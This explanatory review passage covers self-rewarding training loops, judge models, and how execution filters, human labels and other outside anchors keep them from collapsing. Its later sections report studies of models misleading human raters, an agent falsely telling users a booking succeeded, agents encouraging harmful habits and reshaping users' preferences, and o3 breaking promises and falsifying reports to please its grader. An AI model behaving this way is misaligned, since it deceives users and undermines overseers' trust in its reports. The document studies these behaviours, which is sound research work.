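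They also expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts, because people's systematic errors would not cancel out during training. A person who checks only one small claim can also miss a flaw in how the claims fit together. For example, two subclaims could use the same word in different senses, and each would look fine by itself.

### An anchor with no human data in it

Sengupta's paper shows that an anchor can serve its mathematical purpose without containing any human preferences. The paper's system for self-modifying agents keeps the language model frozen and learns which short strategy instruction to add to the prompt. A judge scores each instruction and learns from the agent's recent results, treating the instruction with the higher average reward as preferred. Each update pulls the scores towards a fixed set of anchor scores with a constant weight, and a statistical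 test blocks updates that drift too far from the anchor scores.

Published theorems support the separate ingredients, but Sengupta only conjectures that the combination converges. The anchor scores should come from real human preferences. When developers have none, every instruction gets a default score of zero. Sengupta acknowledges that in the paper's software-engineering runs, the anchor therefore prevented drift from neutrality, not from human preferences.

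This default anchor keeps its weight and the loop can't move it, but it doesn't depend on what people want. It pulls every score towards zero by the same proportion, which by itself makes the judge less confident without changing which instruction ranks first. Any outside information in those runs came from executing code, not from the anchor. A proof of the conjecture would apply to the default anchor as much as to one built from human preferences.

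## How much outside signal is enough in practice?

Running a program is one of the easiest ways to get an outside signal, because a computer can check thousands of answers without human help. Developers still have to decide where in the loop to use that signal. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared using it in the reward with using it in a filter that decides which tasks a model trains on.

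### A filter on the tasks

In their loop, a model writes its own exercises. A single network with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays two roles. As the proposer it writes tasks, and as the solver it answers them. Each round runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes a short Python program, an input for it and a claim about what the program will print.
2. A computer runs the program.
3. A filter decides whether the task joins the training pool. When the filter is on, it admits a task only if the program runs without an error and prints the same thing twice. When it is off, it admits anything in the right format.
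4. The solver predicts the output of tasks from the pool, 16 times each.
5. Training updates both roles.

The solver's reward can be truth-checked, with 1 for predicting the real output and 0 otherwise, or based on self-agreement, with each answer scored by the share of the 16 answers that match it. The proposer's reward rises with the solver's error rate on the proposer's tasks, measured against either the real output or the proposer's own claim.

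Pu and colleagues ran the same experiment on a twin task, which replaces Python with a tiny language they designed. These are the accuracies on each task:

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | real output | real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | real output | self-agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | own claim | self-agreement | 67% | 60% |
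| Off | real output | real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | own claim | real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | real output | self-agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | own claim | self-agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Checking the solver's answers against the truth added only 4 points on Python when the filter was on. Scores ended below 1% with every kind of reward when it was off.

In the unfiltered Python runs, solvers rewarded for self-agreement learned to give the same answer 16 times, whatever the program did. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to its maximum and their true accuracy was close to zero. Solvers with a truth-checked reward also failed, because the pool filled with programs with no definite output, such as those that print items in an order Python randomizes. The "real output" of such a program is partly arbitrary, so even an accurate check against it teaches the solver very little.

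The twin task removes the second problem. Its language has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and uses only whole numbers, so every valid program has exactly one answer. This excludes some of what a filter would otherwise have to remove, and the truth-checked solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without one. The self-agreement solvers still got much worse, so ambiguous outputs can't be the only cause of their collapse.

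The gains on the twin task are less certain than the losses. The test had 150 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Pu and colleagues count the run that scored 58% as unchanged and the one that scored 60% as having learned, though the two differ by three problems.

### What the filter does and doesn't provide

An anchor can thus enter through the data rather than the reward. The filter removes tasks that have no right answer, but it doesn't give the solver the answers to the rest. The loop can't influence the filter, because nothing the model writes changes how Python runs. A self-agreement reward can then work for the same reason that voting often works in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to be scattered.

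Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is sufficient for stability, but their runs lasted at most 700 steps. In the voting experiments by Bingxiang He and colleagues, even the most stable settings declined after about 1,000 steps. The step counts aren't directly comparable, but a longer filtered run might also have declined. Even a stable loop can run out of useful tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older ones. They attribute this limit to a shortage of new tasks at the right difficulty for the solver, rather than to the filter's strictness. Letting in up to 20% of the invalid tasks didn't raise the share that entered the pool.

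Checking one part of the loop against the truth can even speed up the collapse. Two of the unfiltered Python runs rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself, and the one whose proposer used real outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a truth-checked proposer writes cleaner programs, on which a solver can most quickly settle on one answer, right or wrong.

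Clean tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the same pair of rewards reached 67% with the filter, which admits only clean tasks. The proposer's reward may also contribute, since it favours tasks that the solver gets wrong, and on those tasks a self-agreement reward tends to strengthen a wrong answer. The paradox is based on comparing two runs, and on the twin task the truth-checked proposer ended up with the better solver, at 38% compared with 18%. It is clearer that checking the proposer did nothing to protect the solver.

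### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by having it admit a random share of the invalid tasks along with all the valid ones. In these runs, neither role's reward was checked against the truth.

A 5% leak raised the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks from 16 to 44 points. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. It was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but 0.4% with a 40% leak. Even with the 40% leak, the average score on a wider mix of coding tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, although the model had lost the skill it was training on.

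Test scores were therefore a poor warning. The training gap gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the real output of every training task, which a loop without an outside check doesn't have.

The share of invalid tasks in the pool depends on what the proposer writes as well as on the filter's leak rate. Suppose the filter admits every valid task and 5% of invalid ones. If half of the proposer's tasks are invalid, about 5% of the pool will be invalid. If 90% are invalid, that rises to 31%. So even when the leak rate is fixed from outside, the loop can change how much of the pool is invalid by changing what the proposer writes.

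This feedback may explain why the loop was more fragile than expected from theory. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that, on a fixed set of tasks, a model can learn from a faulty checker as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the same rule held for the filter, any leak below 100% would be safe. The comparison is loose because the proof covers errors in the reward, while the leak involves errors in the choice of tasks.

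In a final test, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. The run kept up with a fully strict one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, while the strict run's was 67.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which a 5% leak from the start lowered accuracy by less than a point. Either chance differences between runs are large or a small leak can do sudden damage, and both are reasons not to treat 5% as safe.

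### Adding preferences and rules to the reward

For most requests there is no program to run. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, kept a self-judging model in contact with outside information by mixing three kinds of task in the same training run:

- Mathematics and coding problems with known answers.
- Sets of responses that people or other AI models had already ranked. The model ranks them too, and its reward is how closely the two rankings match.
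- Open-ended requests, for which the model writes eight responses and scores them itself.

The first 100 steps used only the first two kinds, so that the model learned to judge before its own judgements counted.

Including some ranked responses in training improved the judge far more than increasing their share did. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better response, the starting model scored 57.2%. After training on problems and open-ended requests alone, it scored 62.4%. When ranked responses replaced the problems, it scored 84.7%. Doubling the share of ranked responses in another mixture raised the score only from 85.2% to 85.3%. Lu and colleagues didn't test very small shares.

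They also report that their model became a better judge than a separate reward model trained on the same preferences (85.2% against 83.6%). But the 85.2% comes from a mixture without open-ended requests, in which the model never trained on its own scores, so it can't show that a judge stays accurate while the agent is training on its verdicts.

Better evidence for the full loop comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared the agents' answers with reference answers. The score was 44.8% with the full mixture and 42.2% with the separate, frozen reward model. Self-judging also scored higher on this test with two other starting models. However, the anchor's ranked responses come from existing datasets, so they don't cover new kinds of responses the agent starts to write.

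The Qwen team at Alibaba used a smaller anchor in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent acts. A language model acts as the judge and scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25. Some of the training data also come with a program that checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's at a ratio of 9 to 1.

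During training, the model learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team describes the checking programs as an objective anchor against this. The team also told the judge to require exact matches wherever the output is fully determined, and did not show it the model's reasoning.

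A tenth of the reward is a weak deterrent by itself. If the ratio works as a weighted average, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points. Raising the judge's score by 0.56 on each of the five criteria offsets that, so self-praise that raises the scores by more than this would still increase the reward overall. The program's check can decide the outcome only when the judge's scores are close. Because the team used all three measures, its success can't be attributed to the programs alone.

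The team also tried two other rewards and dropped them because training converged slowly or barely at all. One asked a judge which of two predictions was closer to what the real system had shown, and the other asked whether a prediction could have come from a real system. Both compared predictions with reality, but the judge's answers were too unreliable, especially when a prediction was nearly perfect. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer rewards that help training converge, whether or not those rewards are accurate.

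### Comments from another model

An outside signal can also reach the agent without changing its reward. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to two existing self-play systems, AZR and R-Zero. The supervisor is a separate language model that reviews the proposed tasks, the reasoning, the answers and the results of running them. It points out problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the agent's instructions for the next step.

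One of the tests measured how often an agent resists opportunities to game its reward:

| Agent | Before self-play | After self-play | With fixed safety instructions | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| AZR, 7 billion | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| AZR, 3 billion, coding model | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |

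All these scores are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably has only 41 cases. The largest gain, from 34.1% to 73.2%, would then be a rise from 14 cases to 30, which is unlikely to be chance. Some of the smaller differences amount to one or two cases. The supervisor had little effect on coding and mathematics, where no agent's average changed by more than 2 points.

The most useful comments gave execution results, meaning how often the solver's answers passed the system's automatic check. Removing them lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across five measures, while removing any other kind of comment lowered it by between 1.7% and 6.2%. The supervisor's own judgments therefore seem to have mattered less than the results it passed on.

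Having the supervisor review 30% to 40% of the items was enough to get most of the gain. Reviewing more added little, and much larger supervisors improved the results only modestly. All the supervisors and agents belong to the Qwen family, so they may share mistakes that neither more reviews nor a larger Qwen model would reveal.

### Consistency without outside information

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried to steady a self-rewarding loop without adding anything from outside. In each round, the current model and the model from the previous round rank the same responses. If the rankings agree, training trusts them more. With C for the average agreement, from 0 to 1, the training loss is

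C · (loss for the current ranking) + (1 − C) · (loss for the reverse ranking)

The algorithm applies one value of C to every request in a round, so it makes the model less confident overall rather than only on the doubtful comparisons.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with plain self-rewarding and with a version that used an outside reward model, helped by the answer keys. After two rounds, the average accuracies on five sets of questions were:

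| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model | 82.1% | 59.3% |

For Llama-3, the stronger model, consistency did as well as outside information. For Llama-2, consistency prevented a collapse but produced little of the improvement possible with the outside reward. This pattern makes sense if a consistency check can protect a model's existing knowledge but can't add to it.

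Agreement between successive Llama-3 models rose to 0.92, but the judge still ranked at most 70% of test pairs correctly. A judge can repeat the same wrong ranking every round, and CREAM would count that consistency as a sign of reliability.

The correction also disappears when the loop converges. At a fixed point, the current and previous models are identical, so their rankings agree completely and C is 1. The formula then reduces to plain self-rewarding, so any fixed point that CREAM reaches is also a fixed point of the plain method. CREAM can still lead the loop to a better fixed point by preventing early mistakes. In the basic two-step procedure, which omits the consistency term, the model first picks the labels that best fit its own preferences and then trains on them. Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, but their theorem doesn't require any of the labels to be right.

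### What a small set of human labels can detect

If people can label a few hundred responses, the simplest use of the labels is to measure the judge–truth gap. A large gap takes only a few labels to detect. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 94% of the answers when only 20% were correct, so ten labels would almost certainly have revealed the gap.

Small gaps take many more labels to measure. If the judge and the human labels disagree on 15% of responses, a 95% margin of error as small as the gap itself requires about 230 labels for a 5-point gap and about 5,800 for a 1-point gap.

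Rare failures are even harder to detect. If 100 random responses contain no harmful ones, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Developers would also need to collect new labels as the agent changes.

High agreement between the judge and people doesn't rule out a gap either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points. It can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own, so A gets credit for the 15 questions that it and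 the judge both get wrong, while B gets credit for only 5 such questions. A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is better. Using these scores as training rewards would push the agent back towards the judge's mistakes.

### What the labels can correct

Human labels can also correct the judge's average. In the simplest method, called prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large number of responses and people label a few. Then

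corrected average = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled responses

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample, but it can still be imprecise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) splits the estimate's variance into two parts, one that shrinks as the judge scores more responses and one that shrinks only with more human labels.

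Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. With 100 human labels and no judge, the standard error of the agent's estimated accuracy is 4.0 points. Adding unlimited verdicts from the judge lowers it to 3.4 points, or to 3.0 if the verdicts are weighted optimally. Reaching 3.0 points without a judge would take about 175 human labels.

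Dorner and colleagues show that the most a judge can add depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, n human labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. In that case, 100 human labels and any number of verdicts are worth at most 200 human labels. In their experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges evaluated much weaker models. An agent that judges itself, or has caught up with its judge, is likely to fall under this limit.

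Correction still tends to be better than using the few labels alone. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found this on average for two methods across four sets of short texts. Of the two, design-based supervised learning did better overall but was less consistent across datasets.

For training, however, a correct average isn't enough, because shifting every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction has to change some responses' scores relative to others, which requires finding out what kind of response the judge scores too highly.

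### Separating quality from bias

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a common attempt to do this without human labels. Suppose response i has quality θᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if it is written in an elaborate style and 0 if it is plain. Leaving out the effect of the order in which the judge sees them, the probability that the judge prefers a to b is

σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b))

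where σ turns any number into a probability and c is the judge's bias towards elaborate responses. The idea is to estimate c from many comparisons and subtract it.

This can't work without a further assumption. If we add δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtract δ from c, every probability stays the same. A judge biased towards elaborate responses therefore produces the same data as a fair judge when elaborate responses really are better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every value of c fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

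Standard software still returns an estimate, because it assumes that quality and style are unrelated. When that is true, the correction can help a great deal. In a test that Xu and colleagues built to satisfy the assumption, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the 5 fully correct answers among 30. It found 50% before the correction and 82% after. When better responses also tend to be more elaborate, the correction removes real quality. It started to do harm once the correlation between quality and style reached a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. The strongest judges showed little of this bias, so correcting them made no difference.

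A few human labels can be enough to decide whether to correct a judge for a known bias. Xu and colleagues compare the judge's ranking with trusted labels, before and after the correction, and keep the correction only if agreement improves. With ten or more labelled answers, they never kept a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although their sample can only show that the error rate is at most 6%. Ten labels are enough because someone has already identified the bias, and the labels are used only to decide whether to apply the correction.

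The other solution is to show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two are equally good, any preference between them must be bias, and the data then determine c. This needs no human labels, but it still needs an outside judgement that the elaboration adds nothing people value. It also corrects bias only for the features developers think to vary.

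## What if there is no answer key, or people themselves can be swayed?

Most of the clean evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer. Zhou needed an answer key to tell how many wrong answers a judge was accepting. No such key exists for a question such as whether to report a friend's tax fraud, where human utility, U, is what people judge to be right. A loop that trains on such questions could go wrong in the same way without anyone being able to measure it.

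Some checks work without an answer key. Suppose a model blames the landlord when the tenant tells the story, and the tenant when the landlord tells it. We can tell that at least one of these verdicts is probably wrong without knowing who was at fault. But a model that always blamed the landlord would pass this check, so checking for consistency can reveal mistakes but can't show that a verdict is right.

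### A tournament of moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model that learns to argue well about moral questions also learns to judge them well. They collected 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each one pits two duties against each other, so that a person could fulfil either but not both. They then trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, as follows:

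1. The model receives a dilemma and one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, and writes eight answers that argue from that theory.
2. The same model compares every pair of answers for the quality of the argument, once in each order. If its preference depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. Training makes the answers that win more comparisons more probable, with a penalty for being longer than the other seven.

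The judge was reasonably good at the start. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it preferred the same argument whichever came first about two thirds of the time, and those preferences matched the human ratings in 78.5% of cases. Agreement was 93.3% where people strongly preferred one argument.

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside the training set:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
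|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgement didn't improve. It also used "must" and "should" far more often and "because" less often, and the reward favoured words like "must" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

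A model accepts the user's framing if, for example, a tenant asks how to get back at a landlord who "stole" the deposit and the model suggests ways to do so without asking whether the landlord had a right to keep the money. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises to base them on, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the question. An experiment without training fits this explanation. When they showed the original model four examples of direct verdicts, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

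The evidence that the model became easier to lead is weaker than the evidence that it became more decisive. The rise from 5.2% to 7.5% comes from the models' scores for their own answers. When a larger model that took no part in training scored the answers, the rise was 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, but the two judges often disagreed about individual answers. Even the measures of good judgement depend on somebody's values, since the fable test counts only one moral per fable as correct.

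The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. Two variants, one using dilemmas invented by a model, showed the same pattern and sided with the storyteller slightly more often than the main version. The researchers did not have people rate the trained model's arguments or try training against a fixed judge. Without the fixed-judge comparison, the results may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from letting a model judge itself.

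Training also made the judge less consistent when it compared arguments, though the same network became more consistent when it gave verdicts. On arguments written by people, the share of pairs where the judge's preference depended on the order of the two arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

### Tuning a judge to expert scores

Without an answer key, an obvious alternative is to adjust the judge until it agrees with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports an attempt to do this for code quality, which is partly a matter of taste. In each of six rounds, the judge scored 54 collections of code from 1 to 5. The first round used the original instructions, and each later round changed them to bring the scores closer to the reference scores:

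| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, then the score | 28 | 0.57 |

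The paper concludes that telling the judge what to value didn't help, but making it write its reasons before its score did. The second conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the judge matched only three more scores in the last round than in the first, and each round ran once.

Most of the reference scores didn't come from experts either. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 collections, and a language model scored the other 39 after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of theirs on average. With its final instructions, the judge matched 80% of the scores in a tuning set of 15, but only 52% across all 54. The tuning set was probably the 15 that the engineers scored, in which case the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39. The judge may have fitted the tuning set too closely, or the model's scores may differ from those that engineers would have given.

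Even when the reference scores are sound and unchanged, an optimizer can converge to a judge that can't tell good code from bad. In an early version of this loop, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the experts' average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best guide so far.

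The paper describes its optimizers as converging to the judge rather than to the task. In another of its loops, which checked contracts, a software bug had labeled some violations as acceptable, and the optimizer deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match those labels. Legal experts could spot that mistake, but if the labels had recorded opinions about a moral question, it would be much harder to say which were errors.

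### Can people tell when an answer is wrong?

Human raters are the natural standard for questions of value, but an agent can also learn to persuade them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on tasks with right answers, so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. Their models answered questions about long texts or wrote programs. People had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

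| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Model trained on human verdicts about such answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Model trained on general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

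The share of correct answers hardly changed. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for their wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that training had cut off the texts so early that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The judge that provided the reward never saw the texts. The agent couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, so the reward could depend only on how persuasive the argument was.

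Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the full texts, using the reward based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. But they had also switched to a newer model and made other changes. When they kept those changes but cut the texts short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text explains why accuracy didn't improve in the original study, but it can't be the only reason for the reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

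The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human preferences misleads people. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth. Developers can avoid this for programming questions by giving the judge the full problem. They may not be able to avoid it for advice about a career or a marriage, because the consequences appear years after someone rates the answer.

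### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has led deployed systems to mislead people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier studied this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get a thumbs-up from users, all played by other language models. They continued each run until user satisfaction stopped rising, so by the usual signs the loops had converged.

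In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the system's response. The agent learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, where users wanted to hear that a harmful habit was fine, the agent learned to encourage the habit.

It did so even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The agent learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 30 random conversations would miss the problem more than half the time. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

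Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the agent learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The users were simulated, so the experiments show what an agent can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them.

### Satisfying people by changing them

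In these examples, people would object if they knew the facts. A loop can also change what people want, so that they don't object even when they know the facts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give each person a state θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. A person in state θ evaluates what happens using the reward function R_θ.

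In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and rates the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old views. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. Over H steps, an AI that always shows Bob conspiracy theories then earns a total of

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is above 0 from three steps onwards. Over ten steps it earns 800 by the ratings Bob gives along the way. By his original preferences, the same ten steps are worth −1,000.

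Now suppose a judge learns from Bob's ratings in every round. Once he is a believer, the judge predicts his ratings exactly, the agent writes what he rates highest, and more training changes nothing. A survey would find Bob satisfied. The earlier guarantee about accurate judges also holds with no error, but it applies to the preferences the loop gave him, so an anchor must be a signal the loop can't change. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the judge may not help, because Bob would repeat his new preferences.

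They also prove that the incentive is quite general. Suppose a person can be in one of two states, the AI can move them permanently from the first to the second, and the best long-run average reward is higher in the second. Then if the AI plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises the ratings the person gives along the way will move them to the second state, because any loss of reward from the move happens once, while the gain grows with every further step.

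Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. An AI that maximises only the next rating would never show Bob the first conspiracy theory. But it would show clickbait if people enjoy it at first and only later lose trust in everything the AI recommends.

### Whose preferences, and when?

Not all influence is bad. A good teacher or therapist changes what people want, and many are glad afterwards. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with classical music, which he dislikes until he has heard some, the numbers stay the same, but the influence seems much less objectionable. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with alternative stories. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics of the loop whether the change was legitimate, just as we can't tell from it whether a fixed point is good by U.

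Someone has to decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Preferences that count | Argument for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
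| Those the person has at the start | Changing people's minds seems to gain nothing | Locks in early views, and can still lead to changing people |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Lets people change naturally | Gives up on helping them develop better preferences |
| Those at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Rules out influence altogether | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
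| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | The AI can't plan to change later preferences | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| One set chosen as correct, such as those free of known biases | Uses the right standard, if someone can identify it | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those the person could come to have | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the AI | Often allows only doing nothing |

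An AI that serves the preferences a person starts with can still harm them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Current methods make such choices implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks use people's preferences at each moment. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human ratings to using people's final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. If the response has persuaded them of something, their rating reflects that change.

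For Bob, the last rule in the table recommends doing nothing, because his two possible selves disagree about every conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues expect a choice between AI systems that do little and systems whose designers decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other every day without a theory that resolves this problem. Their analysis assumes that designers know how each action would change a person. In practice, designers would have to estimate this, which makes the problem harder.

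### Siding with the grader

Even if developers chose the right preferences and raters applied them perfectly, training could still produce either an agent that does what people want or one that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the two agents behave identically and earn the same reward, so the loop can converge to either. They behave differently when nobody is grading or when the grader makes a mistake.

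Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They work at the evaluation company Apollo Research and at OpenAI, and they tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Their method has three steps:

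1. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

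If the documents described only the grader, the model might infer that users wanted the same thing. The documents rule this out by describing users whose preferences conflict with the grader's.

The first tests used coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of the model sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, on average across 14 sets of tasks, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those alternatives against each other instead, the results changed little over training, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

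The researchers then turned to honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its work only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

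The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Late in training, a gap also appeared on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators. The late version would have looked fairly trustworthy if developers had tested its honesty while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

In the longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method may therefore be better at measuring changes during training than at showing whom a model favours overall. The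 researchers also measured a model whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. That model followed the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 points for the original model.

The evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably do so. If developers penalise such a model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises. The researchers expect the tendency to grow as companies train models for longer and the models learn more about how they are trained.
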